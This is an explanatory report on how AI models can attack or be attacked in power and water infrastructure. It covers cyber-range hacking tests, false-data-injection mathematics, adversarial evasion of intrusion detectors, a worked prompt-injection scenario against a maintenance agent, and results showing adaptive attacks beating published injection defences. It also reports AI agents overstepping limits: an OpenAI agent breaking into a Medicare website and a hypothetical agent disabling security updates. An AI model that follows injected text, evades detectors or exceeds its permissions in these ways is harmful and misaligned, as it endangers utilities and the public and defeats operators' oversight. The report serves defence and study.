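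The agencies think the attackers are mainly studying their targets and preparing for later disruption. As TechInformed points out, the advisory does not attribute the activity to Iran or anyone else, so it may or may not belong to the same campaign.

#### Tests on simulated networks

AISI tests how well AI models can break into simulated networks, called "cyber ranges", by themselves. In April 2026 it reported the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* covers a later round of tests, which included an industrial range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the December results. The Claude models in the table come from Anthropic and the GPT models from OpenAI.

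| Range | What it simulates | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network, which takes 32 steps to compromise | Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version finished 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | The newer Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts; no earlier model had succeeded |
| Zero Energy | A company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra finished 12 of 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra finished all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol finished none |

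An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the attacker a head start. Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates an office network rather than a power station. The result is still relevant to utilities because attackers often reach industrial equipment through office networks. The intruders at the large Polish plant spent months on ordinary Windows machines looking for a route to the control systems.

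Safeguards offer less reassurance than they seem to, because anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. In AISI's cyber tests in 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models. AISI later measured a smaller gap, but warned that open-weight models might not match the closed models' most recent jumps as quickly.

AISI also estimates how fast these abilities grow, based on how long a human expert would need for the hardest tasks that an AI model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this time was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, it would grow nearly sixfold in a year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, which gives less than a threefold increase. Newer models have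 since exceeded the faster projection.

#### Plans for attacks on power and water

Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that the security company Frenos tested ten models on industrial targets. Each model received information about a target, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and had to put together the steps of an attack. Across 2,520 attempts to build a complete plan, three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others that the researchers considered frontier models succeeded 18% to 32% of the time. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded 36% of the time, and the best American one 5%.

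This spread suggests that a model's general reputation poorly predicts how well it can plan industrial attacks. But Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check the comparison, and the company has an interest in selling defences. Planning an attack is also easier than carrying it out, because real equipment may not match its documentation. However, Frenos used a simple setup, and its co-founder thinks better tools would have raised the scores. Even a failed attack can do harm, because unexpected traffic can disrupt industrial equipment.

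#### What defenders see in practice

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. Martin writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that attackers are combining software built for testing a company's own defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency found that AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses. The warning covers many sectors, not just infrastructure.

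Three weeks earlier, British officials had described a surge in newly discovered software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Both observations can be true, since some of the attackers who now use AI would have attacked anyway and may still prefer old flaws and weak passwords to new flaws.

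Many small utilities have been safe mainly because few people had both the skill and the time to attack them. If an expert needs a week to learn each utility's equipment, one person can attack about 50 utilities a year. If AI reduces the week to a day, the same person can attack about 350, and exposed controllers that nobody bothered with before become worth attacking. The Polish and Iranian cases do partly support the view that AI hardly matters if a default password is enough to get in.

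AI also helps defenders. Horne said it helps vendors find and fix flaws faster than ever. Operational technology benefits less because operators are slower to patch it.

RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that Horne's agency judges that attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology across critical infrastructure by 2028. Part of that forecast has already come true in the United States, where the AI-written scripts target old Siemens controllers as well as current ones, but the agency expects such attacks "at scale".

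### How often is the AI itself the target?

The official accounts of these attacks describe AI as the attacker's tool. The devices attacked were not AI systems. In Poland, attackers damaged substation controllers, protective relays, network equipment and Windows computers. In the United States, attackers targeted PLCs and the screens connected to them.

A few campaigns cannot establish an attack rate for thousands of operators, and neither can the many laboratory demonstrations. Tjhay and colleagues corrupted the inputs of a grid assistant in a simulation, and the experiments that Eigner and colleagues surveyed show what an attacker could do under set conditions. Neither shows that anyone has attacked a working utility in these ways.

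Official warnings on this subject are mostly forecasts. In 2025 the NCSC warned about the growing use of AI in critical infrastructure where security controls are insufficient. The report behind that warning is a forecast covering the period to 2027 and does not record past incidents. It describes what the NCSC called a "realistic possibility" that critical systems will become more vulnerable if defences do not keep pace.

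Attacks on infrastructure AI have probably been rare so far, for two reasons. An attacker who can log in to a pump controller with a default password gains nothing by misleading the model that advises the pump's operator. Also, much of the AI in use only makes recommendations, so an attacker who corrupts it still needs a person to act on them. Both reasons will weaken as utilities fix their passwords and give AI more control.

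Attacks may also happen without becoming public. CERT Polska took more than seven months to disclose what happened at the smaller heat plant, even though a turbine had stopped. An attack that only made a forecast slightly worse would attract much less attention. Evidence can also disappear. The attackers reset every remote-access device that investigators examined at the Polish wind and solar farms, and CERT Polska could not recover complete logs from any of them.

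Recognising an attack on a model is harder still, because the symptoms resemble model drift or a faulty sensor. Suppose attackers mislead ten infrastructure AI systems in a year. Investigators recognise one in five of these cases as an attack, and operators publish one in four of the cases that investigators recognise. Each attack then has a 5% chance of becoming public, and the chance that the public hears of none of them is

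0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, or 60%.

The input figures are invented, but they show that a lack of publicly reported attacks would be weak evidence of safety. Better logs would help most with recognizing attacks. The expert quoted by Wilden believes that most utilities cannot reconstruct what data an AI system received before it gave advice. If so, their investigators cannot tell a falsified reading from a model's mistake.

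## How can false inputs mislead an AI system that nobody has broken into?

As in the earlier example, someone can distort a demand forecast by warming an outdoor thermometer, without breaking into any system. Control rooms check incoming measurements for errors, but a standard method looks for readings that disagree with each other, so an attacker can get past it by falsifying several readings in a consistent way. Researchers showed this in 2009 for a statistical calculation that involves no machine learning. Machine-learning models add a second weakness, because many small changes to their inputs can add up to a large change in the output.

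### False readings that agree with each other

Grid operators cannot measure everything they need to know, so they use software to calculate the condition of the whole network from the meter readings they have, a process called state estimation. Control-room staff use the result to predict, for instance, what would happen if a generator failed.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, described how an attacker could falsify the result without setting off the error check. They used a simplified, linear description of the grid:

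z = Hx + e

Here *z* is the list of meter readings, *x* is the list of unknown quantities that describe the grid's condition, and *e* is the list of meter errors. *H* is a table of numbers that converts the grid's condition into the reading each meter should show. Its values depend on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties.

There are normally more meters than unknowns, and because of meter errors no value of *x* fits all the readings exactly. The software therefore chooses the estimate x̂ that makes the sum of the squared differences between actual and predicted readings as small as possible. If all the meters are equally accurate, this least-squares estimate is

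x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz

The remaining differences, z − Hx̂, are the residuals. The software squares them, adds up the squares and takes the square root to get a single number, ‖z − Hx̂‖. If that number exceeds a threshold, it flags bad data.

An example with two meters on the same line shows the weakness. The meters read 10.1 and 9.9 MW, the estimate is their average, 10 MW, and the alarm threshold is 0.5.

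| | Meter A | Meter B | Estimate | Residuals | Combined residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10.1 | 9.9 | 10 | +0.1 and −0.1 | 0.14 |
| Attacker adds 2 to A | 12.1 | 9.9 | 11 | +1.1 and −1.1 | 1.56 (alarm) |
| Attacker adds 2 to both | 12.1 | 11.9 | 12 | +0.1 and −0.1 | 0.14 |

In the last row, the estimate is wrong by 2 MW, but the meter readings are as consistent with each other as they were before the attack, so there is no alarm.

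The same thing happens in a grid of any size. Suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimate by *c* and adds the errors a = Hc to the readings. These are exactly the changes the meters would show if the grid's condition really had shifted by *c*. The new estimate is x̂ + c, and the new residuals are

(z + a) − H(x̂ + c) = (z − Hx̂) + (a − Hc) = z − Hx̂

The residuals have not changed, so if the original readings passed the check, the false ones pass too. The shift *c* can be as large as the attacker likes.

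Liu and colleagues prove that controlling any *m* − *n* + 1 meters is always enough for the attack, where *m* is the number of meters and *n* is the number of unknowns. In the toy case, that means both meters. In the largest grid they simulated, it means more than 800 of the 1,122 meters, but an attacker who can choose which meters to falsify needs far fewer. Ten were enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one chosen unknown, and four were enough to introduce some error at the grid's weakest point.

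The utility could defend against this attack by adding a third, well-protected meter to the line. If that meter reads 10 while the attacker makes the other two read 12.1 and 11.9, the estimate becomes 11.3 and the combined residual rises to 1.64, which sets off the alarm. A few well-protected meters in the right places can therefore be more useful than many unprotected ones.

A false estimate also misleads any AI system that relies on it. If the first line in the earlier example carries 110 MW but the estimate shows 90 MW, the grid assistant will not detect the overload.

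### The worst allowed change to an input

False data injection exploits the check on the data. Adversarial inputs exploit the model itself. Researchers who want to know how vulnerable a model is set a limit on how much an attacker may change an input, then search within that limit for the change that does the most harm. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, write the worst case as

argmax ℓ(M(x′), y), over all x′ in T(x)

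*M* is the model, *x* is the true input and *y* is the right answer. T(x) is the set of altered inputs the attacker may use, such as every set of temperatures within 1°C of the real ones. The function ℓ measures how wrong the model's output is, and "argmax" means the altered input x′ that makes the output most wrong.

Input errors chosen by an attacker can distort a model's output far more than random errors of the same size. Suppose a demand forecast has 100 inputs, and a change of one unit in any input moves the forecast by 0.5 MW, upwards for some inputs and downwards for others. If every input has a random error of one unit, most of the errors cancel out, and the forecast is typically wrong by about 0.5 × √100 = 5 MW. An attacker who knows which way each input moves the forecast can make all 100 one-unit errors push it upwards, for a total of 50 MW. A test with random noise would therefore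 understate the worst-case error by a factor of about ten.

To mislead a model with false inputs, the attacker has to know how the output responds to each input. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal numbers and can calculate these responses directly. The simplest method changes every input once, by the maximum allowed, in the harmful direction. A stronger method takes many small steps and recalculates the responses after each one, because a complex model may respond differently once its inputs have changed.

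In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the model's internal parameters. Some attackers send the model many slightly different inputs and watch how the output changes. Others build the attack on a similar model of their own and hope it also works on the target.

### Experiments on infrastructure models

*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) describes attacks on an AI controller in a simulated local grid with 123 connection points and 20 solar installations. The controller adjusts equipment every hour to keep voltages within 5% of their normal level. Over 50 simulated days without an attack, voltages left that range 650 times. An attacker with full knowledge of the controller then falsified its voltage readings. Falsifying them with a one-step method raised violations to 3,000. A multi-step method raised them to 5,437, even though it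 changed fewer than half of the readings by the maximum amount allowed.

The attacker behind these figures was very powerful and could shift each reading by up to 10% of the normal voltage, twice the distance from normal to the edge of the permitted range. The controller's performance was also mediocre before the attack.

Another simulation gave the attacker less knowledge. After a blackout, operators reconnect customers in stages, and they need to forecast demand so that local generators can cope with each stage. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, falsified the weather data that goes into such forecasts. Their attacker could send queries to the forecasting model but could not see inside it. The simulated grid restarted as four separate islands:

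- In the worst-affected island, four false weather values were enough to leave 81% of demand without power.
- Six false values left 22% of demand unserved in another island.
- In a third, eight false values left about 1% unserved.
- The fourth recovered fully because its generators had enough room to absorb the error.

A small forecasting error can matter a great deal when a grid has almost no spare capacity. In one failed stage, actual demand was 2,844 kilowatts, less than 1% above the 2,822 the plan had allowed for, but the generators that balanced the island could not increase their output quickly enough to cover the difference. A real crew might disconnect a few customers and try again, so the 81% may overstate the lasting harm. Chao and colleagues recommend holding more capacity in reserve for the later stages.

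A large forecasting error can also do little damage. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) attacked a model that forecasts German electricity prices, again with full knowledge of the model. They then simulated factories that use the forecasts to run their machines when power is cheap. One attack was designed to make the forecast as wrong as possible, and the other to turn the daily price pattern upside down so that expensive hours would look cheap. The first produced errors two to three times as large, but the second cost the factories more.

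A factory that expects electricity to cost 40 at night and 80 by day runs at night. If an attacker adds 50 to both price forecasts, the factory still runs at night and loses nothing. If the attacker swaps the forecasts, each is wrong by only 40, but the factory runs by day and pays double. An operator who measures only forecast accuracy would therefore rate the first attack as worse, although only the second costs the factory money.

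Kortmann and Cramer judged that people would probably notice changes larger than about a tenth of an input's normal variation. With changes within that limit, the factories still kept about 90% of the money they saved by shifting production. Larger changes could wipe out the savings.

#### Attacks on the systems that look for attackers

Many industrial sites use machine learning to detect intruders, which gives intruders a reason to mislead it. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could do this on real industrial equipment that mixes liquids. Their attacker was an AI model that learned to delay control signals in ways that wore out the valves and spoiled the product while looking like normal operation. They measured how this affected the share of attacks caught, known as recall, for five types of detector.

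| What the attacker knew about the detector | Reduction in recall |
|---|---|
| Almost nothing (black-box) | 17% to 28% |
| Some details (grey-box) | 29% to 69% |
| Everything (white-box) | Up to 99.95% |

Secrecy about the detector made a large difference but did not stop the attack. The attacker had already reached the controller or its connections to the equipment, so the study covers how an intruder stays hidden, not how one gets in. Pasikhani and colleagues also left out detectors that check readings against the known physics of the process, and these might have done better.

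Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026), in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, tested an attack that sends no queries to the detector. Detectors commonly sort network traffic into fixed time windows and calculate statistics for each one. An attacker who slightly changes the timing of malicious messages can move some of them into a neighbouring window, which changes the statistics without changing the messages' content. This weakened detection of attacks that involve enough messages but made almost no difference to others. An attack that queried the detector repeatedly succeeded more often, but a utility could notice those queries.

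### Training against attacks and proving limits

The most common defence is adversarial training. At each training step, engineers search for a harmful change to an example, then adjust the model to give the right answer for the altered example. The model gradually becomes less sensitive to that kind of change.

Chung and Zhang trained their voltage controller in this way, once against each attack method, and then tested both versions against both methods.

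| Method used in training | Violations under the one-step attack | Violations under the multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 0 | 257 |
| Multi-step | 0 | 0 |

The zeros are impressive next to the original 5,437, but they show only that two particular methods, with the same limit as in training, caused no violations in 50 simulated days. They do not prove that the controller is safe, since a stronger method than the engineers trained against caused 257 violations.

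Adversarial training can also make a model less accurate when nobody is attacking it. Kortmann and Cramer cite studies of solar and wind forecasting that found this trade-off. Chung and Zhang instead found that a controller performed slightly better on clean data after adversarial training, perhaps because the altered examples exposed it to more varied conditions. An operator has to measure the effect for each model.

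Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee of how far a limited change to the input can move the output. The demand formula from earlier, 80 − 2 × temperature, gives 60 MW at 10°C. If an attacker can change the temperature reading by at most 1°C, the forecast stays between 58 and 62 MW. A utility that starts a reserve generator when the forecast exceeds 65 MW can be certain that such a change won't start it. If the attacker can change the reading by 3°C, the forecast could reach 66 MW and the guarantee no longer holds.

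For a large model, the calculation is much harder. One method, bound propagation, calculates the range of possible values at each stage of the model and uses it to calculate the next, through to the output. These ranges are usually wider than the true ones, so the method may fail to certify a safe model. Randomised smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. If the majority is large enough, a small change to the input cannot overturn it. But this guarantee is statistical, because engineers can only test a sample of noisy copies.

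A certificate covers only the kind and size of change that engineers specified in advance, so it gives no protection against the attack described by Liu and colleagues, in which false readings can be wrong by any amount as long as they agree. It also does not show that the original answer was right. Sen and Dasgupta (2026) add in *Trustworthy Edge AI* that robustness techniques often make training more complex, models larger or responses slower, which is a problem for small devices installed next to industrial equipment.

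#### How far the defences generalise

A model that resists one kind of attack may fail against another. In a 2023 benchmark, Dai and colleagues tested 16 image-recognition models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. They report that the best approach had a robustness of only 3.3% against the worst attack tested. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, describes the models' worst-case performance as worse than random guessing.

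The 3.3% figure is now three years old. *Auto-ART* still ranks worst-case robustness across many attacks as the field's most important gap, but it relies on the 2023 benchmark and does not report a new test. Newer training methods cover more attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) combines 18 kinds of meaningful image change with the usual small numerical ones in training, but notes that researchers still need rigorous benchmarks for the trade-offs between them. Today's best models may do considerably better than 3.3%, but there is no equally broad recent figure to confirm this. A result for images is also weak evidence about a demand forecast, whose inputs an attacker can alter in fewer ways.

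Dai and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to resist every future attack, and that developers should also plan to update models after deployment. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) addresses the problem of updating models quickly. In infrastructure, each update has to go through the slow testing that operational technology requires.

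### Do real attackers have enough access and knowledge?

Many of these experiments give the attacker things that would be hard to get in practice. In a longer article with the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) acknowledge that their attacker has to know the grid's current layout, which changes frequently because of maintenance and breakdowns and is normally available only in control centres. Many of the meters are inside protected substations. Experienced operators may notice that something is wrong, and the simplified equations become less accurate for large grids.

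Tests on commercial products also give weaker results than tests on research models. In 2019 *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported that altered signs could consistently deceive one commercial car in real driving. But Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks on four car models from leading brands, using stickers to make the cars miss stop signs and speed-limit signs. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect, and the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

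One likely reason is that the cars remember a detected sign until they pass it. To hide a sign, an attack therefore has to work every time the car might detect it. If the attack works 90% of the time and the car has 20 independent chances to detect the sign, the probability that the sign stays hidden is only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. But the memory that protects against hidden signs also makes false signs easier to create, because one mistaken detection is enough. An attack that works only 10% of the time has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

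Physical processes also restrict attackers. A water tank cannot fill while its inlet is closed, and solar panels do not generate power at night. Kortmann and Cramer had to remove night-time solar power from their false data because it would have revealed the attack. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) cites work by Erba and colleagues showing that realistic manipulation of industrial data has to respect such limits. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) finds that these limits give significant resistance to attack methods that ignore them, but it also develops attack methods that account for them.

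The objection is convincing about how likely these attacks are today. Most attackers have easier options, and white-box results are a poor guide to what an outsider could do. Even the black-box attack by Chao and colleagues needs a lot of access. Their model uses 72 hours of data on four weather variables, and the attacker needs two queries to estimate the effect of each value, or 576 queries per round. A utility that restricts and logs access to its forecasting model could prevent or notice these queries.

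The objection is weaker as a reason to ignore these attacks when designing a system. Attackers can learn more over time. Intruders spent at least nine months inside the large Polish heat and power plant, which would be long enough to copy network diagrams and model files if they could reach them. Liu and colleagues also cite a commercial map that showed every power plant and major substation in North America, and later work on an attack that needs less knowledge of the grid than theirs. Two of the 30 combinations Wang and colleagues tested worked, one of them reliably, and a flaw in one car model affects every car of that model.

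The experiment by Pasikhani and colleagues shows that even an intruder who can already open a valve has a reason to mislead a detector. An obvious attack ends when staff notice it, so hiding the attack can let it continue for weeks.

Operators can set priorities by asking who can change each input. Weather feeds, outdoor sensors and road signs deserve adversarial testing first, because an attacker can sometimes alter them without entering the operator's network. For a model that uses only protected internal measurements, securing the meters and removing default passwords will usually reduce the risk more than adversarial training. White-box tests are still useful for such a model because they estimate the damage an attacker could do with more knowledge than the operator expected.

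## What changes when the AI can read instructions and act?

An attacker who alters a demand forecaster's inputs can only make it produce a wrong number. An AI agent, however, can act on the text it reads, for instance by booking a repair crew or ordering a part. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker may then be able to use the agent's permissions without stealing a password.

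### A maintenance agent reads a supplier's bulletin

Suppose a water utility uses an agent to schedule pump inspections. The agent can read suppliers' documents and change the maintenance calendar. An attacker who controls a supplier's email account sends the utility a service bulletin containing an instruction, in white text on a white page, to postpone the backup pump's inspection by a year. An engineer, who can't see the instruction, asks the agent to update the calendar from the bulletin.

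1. The agent's software combines the utility's standing instructions, the engineer's request and the full text of the bulletin, including the white line, into one prompt.
2. The model responds with a command to move the inspection.
3. The calendar system checks the agent's login, confirms that the agent may move inspections, and makes the change.
4. The agent tells the engineer that the calendar now follows the supplier's advice.

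Nobody has broken into the utility, its computers have no malware, and the login is valid. The harm may come months later, when the main pump fails and the backup also fails because of a worn seal that an inspection would have found.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the tokens so far to calculate a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. An instruction is text that makes some continuations more likely than others.

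Suppose the maintenance agent has a 0.1% chance of postponing the inspection when the bulletin is clean, and a 30% chance when it contains the hidden line. Developers can reduce the 30% chance, for instance by training the model to prioritize its user's request or by putting markers around the bulletin. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the bulletin, and nothing in the model's calculation guarantees that the probability will fall to 0.1%.

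In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's NCSC, David C warns security professionals not to treat prompt injection as a familiar problem. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a command into a website box meant for, say, a supplier's name. Careless software pastes that text into a database command, and the attacker can then read or change the whole database.

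Programmers have a structural fix called a parameterised query, in which the software sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database treats anything in the blank as data, even if it looks like a command. A language model has no equivalent of the blank, because it processes instructions and data in the same way. David C therefore thinks it "very possible" that developers will never fully prevent prompt injection.

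This argument is about how current models work, and it does not rule out a future model that keeps instructions and data apart. That possibility does not change the practical conclusion for an operator choosing an agent today. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker can sometimes deceive the model, and to reconsider using one at all if the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

The history of SQL injection, which is nearly 30 years old, gives some reason for urgency. According to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to rely on SQL without the fix, and it took a decade of breaches to make safer methods standard. Companies are now adding language models to most kinds of software, and this time there is no complete fix.

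### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Developers have published many partial defences, often with near-perfect test results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of them. Two mainly address jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers out of a model, and most of the others address prompt injection. The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that the original tests were too easy because they mostly reused a fixed list of known attacks. A real attacker can study a defence and change the attack until it works.

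One of their methods automates this by having a language model suggest variations on an injection. A program tries each one against the defended system, and the most successful become the starting point for the next round. The table shows how often this kind of search succeeded against prompt injection defences.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Adds markers that distinguish trusted from untrusted text | Above 95% |
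| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate detector to flag suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again on a different task and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how MELON works |

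Attacks from the fixed list succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers, taken together, succeeded every time.

Many successful injections disguised the harmful action as company policy or as a step required to finish the user's task. The maintenance agent faces the same difficulty because genuine suppliers sometimes change inspection intervals, and no detector can tell a genuine change from a false one by its wording alone. A careful engineer could also be fooled, but could phone the supplier to check the change.

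The test conditions favoured the attackers. They had plenty of computing power, and in the detector tests the search program received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which the sender of a false bulletin normally could not get. Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort it would take. The defences are also more than a year old, and the agents in the tests did office tasks rather than infrastructure work. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how often an attack on a utility would succeed today, but they are good evidence that a low score against known attacks is a weak guide to how a defence will perform against new ones.

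Partial defences are still worth having. Nasr and colleagues conclude that detectors can stop unsophisticated attacks, though detectors also flag some harmless text. If an agent reads 500 documents a day and the detector wrongly flags 2% of them, staff have ten harmless documents to check each day.

A low success rate is also less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying, as with the false road signs. If each false bulletin has a 1% chance of deceiving the agent, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

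David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, such as an agent trying to use a function it has no permission for, because they may be evidence that an attacker is refining a prompt injection through repeated attempts.

### Insiders and stolen keys

Attackers can also misuse an agent's permissions without hiding anything in a document. The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) in May with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. One of the guidance's hypothetical cases is an agent that installs security patches and can write to almost any file on a company's devices. A malicious employee outside the IT department asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting a record of network traffic that investigators might need.

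The employee could not have deleted those logs directly. Security specialists call it a "confused deputy" attack when someone with few privileges gets a more privileged program to act on their behalf. The patching agent's software checked the agent's permissions but not those of the person giving the instruction. Limiting the agent, on each request, to the permissions that it and the requester both have would have prevented the deletion.

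That rule does not help if the attacker steals the agent's own credentials. Agents identify themselves to other software with secret keys or tokens, and the agencies warn that attackers can steal these when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or store them carelessly. An attacker with the key can bypass the model and send commands straight to the maintenance calendar, so training the model to refuse harmful requests does not stop those commands. Giving each agent its own short-lived key limits how long an attacker can use a stolen key and what it gives access to.

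Permissions also tend to grow. In another of the agencies' cases, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only when it installs the agent. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. Because everything is logged as the work of a trusted agent, the payments look legitimate and the company is slow to notice.

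### The Medicare portal breach

An agent can exceed its authority even when nobody is attacking it. The agencies describe an agent whose goal is to maximise a system's uptime. It achieves this by disabling security updates, which require a restart, but its owner did not want updates disabled.

In 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, runs the site. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Its task was to research medical spending, and it turned to the Medicare site after trying and failing to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

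OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server through its public interface, without an account or password. The agent read parts of the site's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or passwords, deleted anything or kept its access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

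| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the site |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the incident internally, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw |

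The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the unauthorised access and for the company's handling of the response. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the breach the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website and reports that OpenAI also promised money for Australian cyber defences.

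The breach did little direct damage, and it happened on a statistics site rather than a system that pays for treatment. The agent was an internal test model, not a product that a hospital or utility could buy. But the delays would have mattered a great deal if the agent had altered something. OpenAI did not tell Services Australia about the flaw in the agency's server for 83 days, from 19 June to 10 September, and someone else might have found it in that time.

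Two ordinary precautions could have stopped the agent, and neither requires knowing why it behaved as it did. Services Australia could have fixed the server, which apparently treated data from the public as instructions, much as a website vulnerable to SQL injection does. OpenAI could have restricted the agent's network access to approved sites, or to requests that only read public pages.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports more such incidents at the company, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical", but did not discover or disclose them until months later. These disclosures come from one developer, so they cannot show how common the problem is elsewhere.

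In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that operators should expect such accidents even if they try to prevent them. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems where parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and faults spread before anyone can respond. Many infrastructure systems already fit that description, and agents add parts that behave unpredictably and act quickly. Operators cannot use the theory to estimate how often accidents will happen, but it is a reason to leave time between an agent's decision and its effect, as when the maintenance agent's calendar changes take effect only the next morning.

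### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

If no defence can guarantee that the model will resist deception, the operator has to limit the damage a deceived model can cause. David C recommends deterministic safeguards, in which ordinary software outside the model enforces fixed rules. These rules still apply when deceptive text changes what the model requests.

#### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. The water utility might set these rules for its maintenance agent:

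| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read the calendar and suppliers' bulletins | Allow |
| Bring an inspection forward | Allow |
| Postpone an inspection by up to two weeks | Allow once per inspection |
| Postpone an inspection for longer | Ask an engineer |
| Delete a maintenance record or change a pump's settings | Refuse |

With these rules, the hidden line in the bulletin can no longer postpone the inspection by a year without an engineer's approval. The attacker could still delay it by two weeks. Without the words "once per inspection", the attacker could repeat the trick 26 times and delay it by a year. The rules should apply to every action. In one of the agencies' cases, a system checks permissions only at start-up, and an attacker exploits outdated approvals.

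Rules that restrict the agent make it less useful, and someone has to write them and revise them when the work changes. A rule that is too strict also creates risk, because staff who keep running into it may ask for broader access.

#### Keeping untrusted text away from the power to act

David C recommends that a model have no more privileges than an outside party while it is processing that party's text, an "attractively simple" rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. For example, a supplier cannot move inspections in the utility's calendar, so an agent reading a supplier's bulletin should not be able to move them either.

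Applied strictly, the rule prevents the maintenance agent from doing its job. One compromise is to divide the work between two models. The first reads the bulletin but has no tools, and can only fill in a form with a pump number and an inspection interval in months. Ordinary software rejects any other content and any interval outside a permitted range. The second model can change the calendar but receives only the completed form.

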